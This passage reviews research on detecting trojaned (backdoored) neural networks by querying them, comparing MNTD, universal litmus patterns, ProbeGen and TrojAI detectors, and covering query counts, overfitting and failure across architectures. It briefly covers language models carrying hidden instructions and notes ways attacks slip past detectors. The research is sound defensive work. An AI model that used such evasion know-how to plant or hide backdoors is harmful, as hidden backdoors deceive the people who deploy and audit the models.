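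In the parameter attack, the attacker has a trained network but no training data. The attacker computes a trigger from the network, reconstructs substitute inputs, and retrains the network on them with the trigger added. The trigger isn't random, and on photographs it measured 8 by 8 pixels, larger than any patch in training. A collage of small random patches should do worse on such triggers, but MNTD did slightly better on them. Retraining on reconstructed inputs could easily leave its own traces.

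The latent attack plants a trojan that stays inactive until the user adapts the network to a new task. Xu and colleagues adapted the networks before testing them. The attack appeared after they first proposed MNTD, so they can't have designed the detector around it. The attack's triggers were also computed, but they were 5 by 5 pixels, within the size range of the training patches, so the result fits either explanation.

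### Detection by queries that never saw a trojan

The one-class version of MNTD is the clearest evidence of side effects. It trains without any trojaned networks, so its queries can't encode what triggers look like. It still did very well on electricity data, and on digits it reached an AUC of 97.09% for all-to-all trojans and 98.83% for latent attacks. In these cases, a trojaned network differs enough from clean ones that digit-like or ordinary-looking queries can detect it.

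The one-class version did no better than chance on blended triggers in digits or on parameter attacks, where jumbo MNTD reached almost 100% on digits. In these cases, the jumbo queries must respond to something that training on clean networks alone doesn't find. It could be the triggers themselves, or a side effect too specific to find without trojaned examples.

Some of the side effects seem to be plain loss of quality. In Xu and colleagues' main tests, trojans reduced performance on clean inputs most in electricity data, by 1.7 points for patches and 2.3 for blends, and for blended triggers in photographs, by 1.8 points. The one-class version did very well on both electricity attacks, and its best image result in those tests was on blended triggers in photographs. But it also reached about 86% on speech, where the trojans hardly affected accuracy, so loss of quality can't fully explain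 its results.

Learned queries could also capture a difference in training set size. Xu and colleagues make trojaned shadow models by adding poisoned copies to the clean data, so these models train on 5% to 50% more examples than clean ones. Training on more examples can, for instance, make a network more confident. This difference is unrelated to the trigger, and a detector that relied on it would fail against an attacker who replaced clean examples instead of adding to them.

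### Changing the size of the trigger

Kolouri and colleagues ran one test that bears directly on the collage idea. They trained five patterns on traffic-sign networks with 7-by-7-pixel triggers and tested them on networks with 5-by-5-pixel triggers. The AUC was 0.83, and it was 0.80 when the sizes were swapped. With matching sizes, five patterns had reached 0.88 on the VGG-like networks and 0.96 on the ResNet-like ones. They do not specify which architecture they used for the size test, so the drop in AUC could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.16.

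We would expect this loss if the patterns were collages, because a pattern full of 7-by-7 patches contains few good copies of 5-by-5 ones. But a trigger's size may also change its side effects. For example, a larger patch affects more of the network's early features, and a classifier tuned to one size of effect could misjudge another. The AUC is still well above chance in both directions, so the patterns don't depend on an exact match in size.

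If larger triggers caused larger side effects, patterns trained on small triggers should do well on large ones. If the patterns were collages, training on large triggers should transfer better, because every 7-by-7 patch contains nine overlapping 5-by-5 patches. The results slightly favor the collage explanation, but the difference of 0.03 is too small to draw a conclusion without repeated runs.

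### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Almost all of these tests compare a clean network with a trojaned one, and the two differ in several ways. The trojaned network was trained on images with patches and on wrong labels, may have had more training examples, and has learned to respond to a trigger. A researcher could find out which of these differences the queries detect by training control networks that match the trojaned network in everything except the trigger response.

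One group of control networks would train on the same extra images with the same patch but correct labels, and so would learn to ignore the patch. A second group would train on extra images mislabeled as the target class but without a patch, so they would have no trigger to learn. The researcher would run an existing detector on both groups without retraining it. If it scored them like trojaned networks, it would be detecting side effects of unusual training data, whereas scoring them like clean networks would mean it detects something that comes with the trigger response itself.

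That experiment would not rule out side effects from learning to respond to the trigger, as in the HTell example. A second experiment could avoid them by building the trojan by hand. Sarangi and colleagues proved that a small addition to a ReLU network can change its output in a narrow region and nowhere else. A researcher could attach such an addition to a clean network and gradually widen the region, so that the trojan responds first only to the exact trigger and then to rougher copies of it. Outside the region, the outputs would be identical to the clean network's, so a detector could succeed only if one of its queries came close enough to the trigger. The width at which it began to succeed would show how close the queries come.

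Checking which class responds most strongly to the queries would not show whether they contain near-copies of the trigger. In a trojaned network, near-copies should make the target class respond most strongly, but Yu and colleagues found that the target class also over-responds to random features.

### When learned queries lose to random ones

In Kahana and colleagues' test on networks that store pictures of clothing, random queries beat directly optimised ones. This was one of the four tasks they studied, none of which involved trojans. Another used networks that store handwritten digits. In both, each network takes a position in its picture and outputs the brightness there. The other two tasks were to predict how accurate small CIFAR-10 classifiers are on new images.

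For the picture tasks, the random queries were random positions. For the CIFAR-10 tasks, they were "dead leaves" images, made by overlapping random shapes. These images have edges and areas of even colour, like photographs, but show no real objects. They are a more demanding comparison than the random noise used in the trojan experiments.

With 128 queries, the results were:

| Task | Measure | Random queries | Directly optimised queries | Queries from a shared generator |
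|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the stored digit | accuracy | 95.9% | 95.5% | 98.4% |
| Name the stored clothing | accuracy | 85.6% | 80.8% | 87.7% |
| Predict accuracy, first CIFAR-10 collection | rank correlation | 0.917 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| Predict accuracy, second CIFAR-10 collection | rank correlation | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.889 means the classifier picks the more accurate of two networks about 94% of the time, and 0.932 means about 97%.

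Outside the clothing task, random queries did about as well as directly optimised ones on digits and the second CIFAR-10 collection, and slightly worse on the first. With 64 queries the results were similar, except that random queries also had a small lead on digits, 89.9% against 87.3%.

Kahana and colleagues found fine, almost adversarial patterns in the optimised images, similar to those used to fool image classifiers. They suspected overfitting because such patterns can strongly affect the networks used in training but have a much weaker effect on others.

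Overfitting of this kind is a plausible explanation for images, but less so for the picture tasks, where random queries had their clearest advantage. Each query there is only a position, so 128 queries contain just 256 adjustable numbers. Kahana and colleagues also found that direct optimisation put some of these positions far outside the picture, where the networks' outputs had never been trained. Poor placement therefore seems a more likely explanation for these tasks than overfitting.

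Their alternative, ProbeGen, produces all the queries with one shared generator G:

xⱼ = G(zⱼ)

Each query has its own short code zⱼ of 32 numbers, and training adjusts the codes, the generator and the classifier together. The generator is a stack of linear layers, so for image inputs every query is a weighted mixture of the same 32 basic images, possibly with a constant image added. If 128 queries are separate colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, training can adjust 393,216 values independently. With the generator, each query has only 32 values of its own, and any improvement that training makes to the basic images through one query is available to the others.

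Kahana and colleagues built their query generator from several linear layers, even though a single linear layer could compute the same functions, because earlier research had found that gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions when a linear function is split up in this way. For images, the layers are also convolutions, which build the picture from local pieces at several scales. Adding nonlinear activation functions between the layers let the generator express more patterns, but it widened the gap between training and test results and lowered performance on new networks. Replacing the convolutions with fully connected layers, which are less constrained, also made the results worse.

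The generator outperformed direct optimisation on all four tasks, by about 7 points on clothing and 3 on digits. In the picture tasks, it also moved the positions onto the object, where one would expect the useful information to be.

### How far this applies to trojans

Predicting a network's accuracy from random inputs is probably easier than using them to find a trojan. Kahana and colleagues noticed that less accurate networks gave more uniform probabilities on the generator's queries. They trained a second classifier only on the entropy of each answer, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and it still reached a rank correlation of 0.877. Almost any reasonable image reveals a network's general level of confidence, so optimised images may add little.

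A trojan can leave that general level unchanged. Random static was close to useless in most of the ULP experiments. With five patterns, learning them raised the AUC by about 0.3 to 0.4 on every dataset except MNIST. The learned patterns may have overfitted, but they kept most of their advantage on new networks. The penalty on rough patterns may have helped, since it limits the kind of fine detail that Kahana and colleagues saw in their optimised images.

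MNTD has no such penalty and might gain more from a generator. Nobody seems to have published a test of a shared generator on trojaned networks. The Tiny-ImageNet networks from the ULP experiments would suit one, since MNTD was close to chance on them. Kolouri and colleagues released their trained networks, so the test wouldn't require training a new collection. It should include dead-leaves images as well as static, because litmus patterns may outperform static partly because they look more like images.

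## How many queries are needed?

The main results for both MNTD and ULPs used ten queries. The number needed depends on the variety of triggers, how much information each answer contains, and the number of shadow models. More queries also give the meta-classifier more features to overfit.

### One, five and ten patterns

Kolouri and colleagues tested ULPs with one, five and ten patterns, and did the same with noise images. These are the AUCs:

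| Networks | Learned: one | Learned: five | Learned: ten | Noise: one | Noise: five | Noise: ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

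Increasing the number of patterns from one to five gives nearly all the improvement. On the ResNet-like traffic-sign networks, the detector ranks 45% of the pairs of clean and trojaned networks in the wrong order with one pattern, but only 4% with five. Going from five to ten changes the AUC by at most 0.02 on any dataset. Two or three patterns might already be enough, but the experiments don't include those numbers.

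On Tiny-ImageNet, ten patterns did slightly worse than five, possibly by chance. If half of the 2,000 networks were used for testing, the random choice of test networks would typically shift the AUC by about 0.01, and a second training run would probably produce slightly different patterns.

More noise images usually made detection worse. On four of the five sets of networks, ten noise images had a lower AUC than one.

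Xu and colleagues chose ten queries for MNTD because that number "already works well", and they write that performance is not sensitive to the choice. They give no results for other numbers, so it's unclear how widely this holds. For ULPs, performance changes little between five and ten patterns but a lot between one and five.

### Why kennen used a hundred or more

Oh and colleagues needed far more queries to infer the design of digit classifiers. With fixed real images, 100 queries gave much of the information, but average accuracy kept rising until about 500. With learned images, accuracy levelled off near 1,000 queries. For the classifiers of everyday photographs, going from 100 to 1,000 real images raised accuracy from 90.4% to 94.8%.

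One reason is that kennen predicts twelve attributes at once. Nine of them can be set independently, giving 18,144 combinations, and singling out one combination takes 15 yes-or-no answers, while a trojan detector has to give only one. The average accuracy over the twelve attributes also keeps rising as long as any of them still benefits from more queries.

Answering a single question about a network can take very few queries. Kennen-i optimised one image to reveal the width of a network's filters and was right 88.5% of the time, using only the digit that the network chose. Kennen-o was right 84.6% of the time on the same question, using 100 real images and the network's full output probabilities.

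Other yes-or-no questions are harder. One learned image identified dropout in only 77.0% of cases, against 94.6% for 100 real images. For ensembles, one learned image did slightly worse than guessing, and 100 learned images reached only 60.2%. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how strongly a property affects the model's outputs. The ULP results suggest that the trojans in those experiments affect outputs fairly strongly.

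Kahana and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. For networks that store pictures of clothing, going from 16 to 128 directly optimised queries raised accuracy from 68.6% to 80.8%. For predicting how accurate a CIFAR-10 classifier is, the same increase raised the rank correlation only from 0.882 to 0.889. Switching to queries from the shared generator helped more than adding queries. With 32 of them, accuracy on the clothing task reached 84.4%, and with 16, the rank correlation on the CIFAR-10 task reached 0.926.

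### What each extra query costs in overfitting

With k queries and c classes, the meta-classifier receives k × c numbers. Each query also has its own pixel values for training to adjust. For ten queries, this gives:

| Experiment | Numbers the meta-classifier receives | Adjustable pixel values | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 30,720 | 4,096 shadow models |
| ULPs, MNIST | 100 | 7,840 | 900 for training |
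| ULPs, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 30,720 | 800 for training |
| ULPs, Tiny-ImageNet | 2,000 | 122,880 | 2,000 for training and testing together |

Overfitting is the greatest concern in the Tiny-ImageNet row. A weighted sum of 2,000 numbers plus a constant can generally fit any set of scores for 2,001 networks. The meta-classifier there could label every training network correctly even if the outputs contained no information about trojans, in which case it would do no better than chance on new networks.

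This probably explains why extra noise images do harm. On Tiny-ImageNet, each one adds 200 numbers that the meta-classifier can use to memorise the training networks, but hardly any information about trojans. On MNIST, ten images give only 100 numbers for 900 networks, so a perfect fit is not guaranteed, but the classifier can still fit more chance correlations than it could with one image. An extra learned pattern also makes overfitting easier, but it adds some information about trojans, and up to about five patterns this information outweighs the added risk.

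The risk of overfitting is lower than the pixel counts suggest. MNTD has 7.5 adjustable pixel values per shadow model on CIFAR-10, and the Tiny-ImageNet experiment has at least 61 per network, or about twice that if half the networks were set aside for testing. But the pixels can affect the verdict only through the k × c outputs, and many changes to an image leave those outputs almost the same. ULP training also penalises rough patterns. Overfitting was a problem for directly optimised queries in some of Kahana and colleagues' tasks, but the litmus patterns still reached an AUC above 0.9 on new Tiny-ImageNet networks.

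Doubling the number of queries doubles both counts but leaves the number of shadow models unchanged. To look for the best number, a defender can train detectors with, say, one, two, five, ten and twenty queries and compare them on held-out shadow models. Xu and colleagues set aside 256 clean and 256 trojaned networks for validation, which would be enough for a rough comparison.

### Variety of triggers

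In the toy example with two distant triggers, each trigger needed its own query. If real triggers behaved like that, the number of queries would have to grow with the number of triggers. The ULP experiments can't rule this out on their own. Their training networks contained only ten different patches, so ten patterns could in principle specialise in one patch each, although five patterns did about as well as ten. MNTD is stronger evidence, because its ten queries worked for 2,048 trojaned shadow models whose attacks were drawn separately, so each query must be useful against many triggers.

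Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, derived a formula for how the number of queries grows with variety. They treat the differences between models as made up of r separate "directions". Each direction shows up on some queries and is invisible on others. If a direction is invisible on a share ρ of all queries, then m randomly drawn queries all miss it with probability ρᵐ. The probability that they completely miss at least one of the r directions is then at most

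r · ρᵐ

The following table uses this formula to find how many random queries bring that probability below 5%:

| Share of queries that reveal a given direction | 1 direction | 5 directions | 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 117 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | about 6,000 |

Going from one direction to 20 only about doubles the number of queries needed. The share of useful queries matters much more, and query tuning increases it. Random noise may belong near the bottom of the table for most trojans, while training can make nearly every query useful. The formula assumes independent random draws, so it doesn't give the right number for queries trained together, which can also each cover different directions.

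Extra queries are less likely to help against trojans that differ from those in training. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tried ULPs on eight networks trojaned with a different attack, and increasing the number of patterns from one to ten raised the number of networks detected from zero to one. Ten patterns also did poorly on the mixed collection that Edraki and colleagues built, though they attribute this to the mixture of architectures.

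### Information in each answer

A detector with good queries doesn't always need many outputs per query. A Tiny-ImageNet classifier returns 200 logits for each query, but MNTD detected trojans almost perfectly in its electricity networks, which return a single number.

Cutting down the outputs can still lose a lot. With 100 real images, Oh and colleagues compared several kinds of answer:

| What the network returns | Average accuracy over twelve attributes |
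|---|---|
| Probability of every digit | 73.4% |
| All digits in order of probability | 69.7% |
| Least likely digit only | 54.4% |
| Most likely digit only | 39.5% |
| (Chance) | 34.9% |

The most likely digit reveals little because good classifiers nearly always agree on it. They agree much less about the least likely one.

Hwang and Seok (2026) give exact query counts for a related problem in *What Response Marginals Miss*, where the defender has to find a working trigger instead of deciding whether a network is trojaned. In one version, the defender knows that the suspect is one of 48 trojaned networks, each with a different trigger, and can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. If an answer reveals only whether the network chose the target class, the defender may need 47 queries. If it reveals which class the network chose, five queries are always enough for one family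 of 48 networks, but a second family can require 15.

The two families look the same by simple measures. In both, each trigger works on its corresponding network, and each query produces every label equally often across the 48 networks. They differ in which networks give which label. In the easier family, some queries split a group of 32 networks in half, and five such splits single out one network. In the harder family, a query may eliminate only one candidate. Hwang and Seok also trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that gave exactly the answers the theory requires. Their result suggests a reason to train queries together, since a query that is informative on its own may only duplicate the information from another.

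A defender with white-box access can use far fewer queries. Sarangi and colleagues proved that if the activity of every layer is visible, the number of queries that is enough to identify a network depends on its widest layer instead of its total number of weights. For example, a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and a smooth activation function such as tanh has 79,510 weights. Under their general result, the number of queries is 159,021 when only the outputs are visible. When the hidden layer is visible too, 785 are enough for almost all settings of the weights. In their experiments, which used 16 to 256 queries, a detector that read the hidden layers did at least as well with half as many queries as one that read only the outputs.

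### Number of shadow models

Oh and colleagues trained kennen-o on between 100 and 5,000 networks. Each additional network helped less than the one before, but accuracy was still rising at 5,000. With fixed images, accuracy stopped improving at about 500 queries. Beyond that point, a defender would do better to use the computation for more networks than for more queries.

Helm and colleagues show in a simulation that more queries can't make up for having too few labelled models. Each simulated model had a number of hidden yes-or-no properties, and its label depended on whether the number of "yes" properties was odd or even. With ten properties there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the classifier had only 100 labelled models to learn from. It stayed close to chance however many queries it used. This label is especially hard to learn because changing any single property reverses it, and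 trojans are probably easier. But in an easier version with five properties, the failure rate also stopped falling at a level set by the number of labelled models.

### Larger networks

The evidence that ten queries are enough comes from small classifiers and a limited range of attacks. The largest images in the ULP experiments were 64 by 64 pixels, and every trigger was a small patch. MNTD's image attacks were more varied, but its image classifiers were smaller.

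Larger images add adjustable pixel values to each query, and more classes add inputs to the meta-classifier. For a typical classifier of everyday photographs, with images of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, ten queries would have about 1.5 million adjustable pixel values and give the meta-classifier 10,000 numbers. The defender would also have fewer shadow models, because each takes much longer to train. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 digit classifiers but had only 19 classifiers of everyday photographs, all ready-made. Ten directly optimised queries might then overfit badly, and a defender might do better with fewer queries or a shared generator.

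Nobody seems to have measured how many learned queries trojan detection needs on large networks. The closest recent evidence comes from Helm and colleagues, who studied language models and selected questions from a fixed pool instead of optimising them. In one task, they set up 120 versions of a question-answering system built on Ministral 8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Some versions could look up an invented company's restricted financial or personnel documents, and a classifier trained on 80 labelled versions had to identify those versions from their answers.

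The error was close to zero by ten queries with questions the method had rated as informative, but still above 10% at about 20 queries with questions rated as uninformative. The method also found a single main direction of difference in this task and in two others, which involved models trained on political questions and models with a hidden instruction to recommend natural remedies.

Ten queries can be enough for a much larger model when its hidden property affects its answers to ordinary questions. For example, questions about finances expose a system's access to restricted financial documents. But a trojaned model answers ordinary questions normally, so a pool of them may not contain ten informative ones.

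## Why do learned queries often fail on another architecture?

A defender would like to tune queries once and use them on any network for the same task, whatever its design. The format of MNTD and ULPs allows this, since every ten-class network returns ten scores per query, and Kolouri and colleagues describe their method as agnostic to architecture. But training optimizes the queries only for the shadow models, which usually share one design. The detectors' developers found moderate drops in performance on new designs, while other researchers, testing on other collections of models, often got results close to chance. Those collections also had different triggers, classes and training procedures, so architecture may explain only part of the failure.

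### Litmus patterns on random designs

Kolouri and colleagues tested their patterns on traffic-sign classifiers with new designs. They tuned ten patterns on networks that shared one VGG-like design and another ten on networks that shared one ResNet-like design. For the test, they trained 600 VGG-like networks with random depths, numbers of convolution filters and sizes of fully connected layers, and 400 ResNet-like networks with random depths and numbers of filters. Half of each group had a trojan.

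Both sets of patterns still worked on random networks of the same type. They also worked on the other type, but less well, and Kolouri and colleagues recommend tuning patterns on the type of network the defender wants to inspect. They published these results as curves of the share of trojans caught against the share of false alarms, without AUCs, so the size of the loss is hard to estimate precisely.

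Of all the published tests, this one comes closest to changing only the architecture, because the same people trained all the networks on the same 43 kinds of sign. That also makes it an easy test. The two fixed designs both began with a spatial transformer, which learns to crop, rotate and rescale an image before the rest of the network classifies it, so they may have been more alike than VGG and ResNet networks usually are.

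### MNTD on designs left out of training

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on larger networks that tell dogs from cats in photographs from the large ImageNet collection. They used six well-known network designs, taking each in turn as the target and training the meta-classifier only on shadow models of the other five. Because these networks are harder to train, the defender got 10% of the 20,000 training images instead of 2%. The defender trained 64 shadow models of each design, half of them trojaned, so the five designs in each test gave 320 shadow models (Xu and colleagues write 640).

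| Design left out of training | Related design still in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 81.25% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 83.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-169 | 89.84% |
| DenseNet-169 | DenseNet-121 | 82.03% |
| MobileNet v2 | none | 87.89% |
| GoogLeNet | none | 85.94% |

Each of these figures comes from only 16 clean and 16 trojaned target models. That makes 256 pairs, of which MNTD put 208 in the right order for ResNet-18, but the pairs all reuse the same 32 networks. For an AUC of A with n networks of each kind, the usual formula for the standard error is

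SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / n²

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates the probability that two random trojaned networks both score higher than one clean network, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates the probability that one trojaned network scores higher than two clean ones. With A = 0.85 and n = 16, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and the standard error is 0.07, so a 95% interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.71 to 0.99.

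The six AUCs vary less than we'd expect from this error alone, so they aren't evidence that any design is harder than the others. Having a related design in the training set doesn't seem to help, since the two designs without one did slightly better on average than the four with one. The average over all six designs is more reliable, at about 85% with a standard error of around 3 points, so MNTD clearly does better than chance on designs that weren't in its training set.

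It's harder to say how much the change of design lowered the AUC, because Xu and colleagues give no result for this task with shadow models of the target's own design. They also used 320 shadow models, compared with 4,096 in the main tests, and they expect more would raise the AUC. So MNTD might have scored 85% here even without a change of design.

These AUCs also can't reveal a badly placed cut-off, because each is computed on networks of a single design. A buyer with only one network to check needs the cut-off to be right. Suppose clean and trojaned networks score 1 and 3 for familiar designs, but 4 and 6 for a new one. The AUC is 1 for each design, but a cut-off of 2 labels every network of the new design trojaned. Pooling familiar and new designs in equal numbers would give an AUC of 0.75, because the trojaned networks of the familiar designs score below the clean networks of the new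 one.

### Mixed designs in Odysseus

The CIFAR-10 networks in Odysseus use four architectures: DenseNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and ResNet18. ULPs classified 68.6% of these networks correctly, compared with 92.5% for MNTD. Edraki and colleagues believe the mix of architectures explains the poor result for ULPs, but they did not test this by running ULPs on one architecture at a time.

The result also concerns a different problem from the one Xu and colleagues studied. Edraki and colleagues trained the detectors on 80% of the collection and tested them on the rest, so the detectors had probably learned from all four designs. If architecture caused ULPs to fail, it did so because the collection mixed designs rather than because any design was new to the detectors.

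MNTD fell to 64.2% in its original mode, where it apparently trained on its own shadow models instead of Odysseus networks. The shadow models would differ from the Odysseus networks in their attacks, their amount of training data, and perhaps their architecture.

Changing the triggers or the training procedure can lower accuracy just as much as changing the architecture. When Edraki and colleagues used colour filters as triggers, MNTD's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 61.4%, a loss of 31 points. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with added noise, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, accuracy was 71.9%, a loss of 21 points. Such differences alone could explain the 28-point gap between the two modes.

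### Near chance on TrojAI networks

The contrast between ULPs' 96.5% on the Tiny-ImageNet networks from their own experiments and the scores of 49% to 65% that both detectors got on rounds 0 to 2 of TrojAI looks like strong evidence against transfer across architectures. However, the two collections differ in almost every respect:

| | Tiny-ImageNet networks | TrojAI networks |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | one | three in round 1 |
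| Classes | 200 | 5 in rounds 0 and 1, 5 to 25 in round 2 |
| Attacks | one source class to one target class | one, two or many source classes to one target class |
| Triggers | 7-by-7-pixel patches from a set of 20 | randomly generated polygons in round 1 |

Neural Cleanse is not trained on other networks, so a mismatch between training and target architectures can't affect it. It still scored only 57% to 65% on the three rounds, about the same as MNTD and ULPs, so much of the difficulty must have other causes.

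The trojans are still detectable. Edraki and colleagues' detector, which doesn't learn from other networks, scored between 73% and 85% on the same rounds. It looks for a single small change that makes a network misclassify many clean images. On the Tiny-ImageNet networks it reached only about 76%, well below ULPs. Learning from example networks seems to help a lot when the examples closely match the target, but little when they don't.

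### Failures with a single design

ULPs can also do badly when every network has the same design. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, used them as a baseline for a detector that looks for unusual patterns of correlation between neurons. They trained four small collections of digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, each collection with a single design, and planted the same trigger shape in a random corner. ULPs classified 55% to 71% of the networks correctly, depending on the collection. The training and test networks differed even less than in the original ULP experiments, where the test triggers were new.

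The likely cause is the small size of the collections. Each had 120 or 140 networks, and Zheng and colleagues trained on 80% of them, while the original experiments trained on 800 or more. Three of the collections had only 96 training networks. Ten patterns give 100 numbers per network, so the meta-classifier could have memorised all 96.

Zheng and colleagues also split TrojAI's round 1 by architecture. ULPs reached 63% on both the ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121 networks, while Edraki and colleagues had got 56.9% on round 1 as a whole. The two groups trained the detector differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that mixing architectures lowered the score by about six points. Even on a single architecture, ULPs scored far below their original results.

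### Detectors in the TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), examines how well the competing teams' detectors worked on different networks. Most of these detectors analysed weights or reconstructed triggers, so the findings apply only indirectly to learned queries.

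The evaluators ran the image detectors submitted in each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from the other two rounds. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly on the others. One team's round 4 detectors did well only on round 4. Another team's round 4 detectors worked on rounds 2 and 4 and fairly well on round 3, and that team's detectors had become more general from round to round.

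The evaluators also found overfitting within a round. One team made three submissions to round 4 that did very well on the training networks but poorly on hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training networks but met the round's target on the hidden ones.

A separate analysis measured which properties of a network affect detection. The evaluators trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no rules, to imitate each successful detector, then calculated how much each property shifted its accuracy. In round 4, architecture shifted accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while the number of classes shifted it by 5.4 points and the share of training images with the trigger by 8.4. Architecture also shifted accuracy by at most 2 points in two later rounds on finding objects in images.

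Results were less uniform in Round 11, where architecture mattered little on average but some teams' detectors varied widely in accuracy from one architecture to another. The table gives these teams' accuracy on three architectures, in per cent. The newest, the vision transformer, works quite differently from a convolutional network. It divides the image into patches and calculates how they relate to one another.

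| Team | MobileNet v2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67.2 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 83.8 | 83.3 | 75.7 |

These results probably understate the problem of unfamiliar designs. The teams had example networks from each round to train on, and the analysis mostly covered detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85, so a detector that failed on one of the main designs would have been unlikely to qualify. Reese and colleagues show that a good detector can handle several designs when its training covers them, as MNTD did on Odysseus.

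### Outputs identify the architecture

Architecture could interfere with learned queries in several ways. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but not in trojan detectors, so any link to the failures is conjecture.

A network's outputs contain a lot of information about its design. For example, kennen-o named the family of ImageNet classifiers with 90.4% accuracy. Oh and colleagues tested it on one network from each family that they had left out of training, so it hadn't simply memorised individual networks. In their two-dimensional map of the digit classifiers' outputs, which placed similar outputs close together, the networks with dropout and those with tanh activation formed visible clusters.

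A trojan detector has to find the trojan's effect on the outputs among these larger, unrelated differences. In the simplest case, the raw score of a network is

a = v + τ · b + δ

where v is a constant, b is 1 for a trojaned network and 0 for a clean one, τ is the effect of a trojan and δ is the effect of the design. If δ is 0 for the shadow models, the best cut-off is v + τ/2. The detector then flags clean networks of a new design if δ is greater than τ/2, and misses trojaned ones if δ is less than −τ/2. The ranking within the new design stays perfect, as in the example with scores of 4 and 6.

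Training on a single architecture doesn't keep δ small. Every shadow model has the same δ, so the loss doesn't depend on how sensitive the queries are to architecture. When the shadow models have different architectures, a query that responds more to the architecture than to the trojan leads to wrong scores, so gradient descent changes the query.

In practice, τ may also depend on the architecture. A query that gets a strong response from trojaned VGG networks might get almost none from trojaned ResNets. This would also lower the AUC, which changing the cut-off could not fix.

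### Patterns that fit one family

Experiments with adversarial perturbations give a reason to expect such a weaker response. Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually compute them by gradient descent on the pixels, which is also how defenders compute learned queries. Oh and colleagues computed nearly invisible perturbations on some ImageNet classifiers and tested them only on other classifiers, the targets. The table gives the percentage of 100 images that each target misclassified.

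| Perturbation computed on | SqueezeNet | VGG | VGG with batch normalisation | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNet | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGG | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
| ResNet | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNet | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| One network from each family | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

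Without a perturbation, the classifiers got about 31% of the images wrong on average. Perturbations from the same family raised this to about 86%, and those from another family to about 61%. So a perturbation kept a little more than half of its effect when applied to another family. The loss was smaller between related designs. Perturbations from plain VGG networks worked as well on VGG networks with batch normalisation, an added step that rescales the signals inside the network, as they did on plain ones.

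If learned queries behave like this, trojaned ResNets should still respond to patterns tuned on VGG networks, but more weakly. That would fit the moderate loss that Kolouri and colleagues found between the two types. They also say their method was inspired by adversarial perturbations, particularly universal ones, where a single perturbation fools a network on most images. Kahana and colleagues saw almost adversarial patterns in some of their directly optimised queries.

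The analogy to adversarial perturbations is limited because learned queries don't have to be nearly invisible. That constraint may make a perturbation depend on fine details that only a few networks react to. A learned query can use strong, large-scale patterns, which the smoothness penalty in ULPs encourages. Nobody appears to have measured how the response to a litmus pattern changes from one architecture family to another.

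### Scores on a different scale

Two networks can predict the same class for every image and still produce logits of very different sizes. For example, doubling all of a network's logits never changes which class scores highest, but it does change the output of a meta-classifier that takes a weighted sum of the logits.

Suppose the weighted sum is 2 for a clean network and 4 for a trojaned one, and the constant is −3. The scores are −1 and +1, so the meta-classifier classifies both correctly. For another design with logits twice as large, the sums are 4 and 8 and the scores are +1 and +5, so the meta-classifier classifies the clean network as trojaned. Converting the logits to probabilities first would not fix this, because larger logits give more extreme probabilities.

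Architectures plausibly differ in scale, since they differ in depth and in how they normalise signals, but none of the cross-architecture tests measured this. The nearest evidence comes from *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, which found that clean target models generally scored above MNTD's cut-off. This suggests that scores can shift between shadow and target models.

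A defender could remove differences in output scale by using only the order of the classes. Doing so lowered kennen-o's accuracy by less than four points on digit classifiers. The drop might be larger in trojan detection, where the size of the target class's logit could be an important clue. A defender who can train a few clean networks with the suspect network's architecture could also run the detector on them and adjust the cut-off to their scores. That would correct a shift in the scores but not a weaker response to the trojan.

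### The number and order of classes

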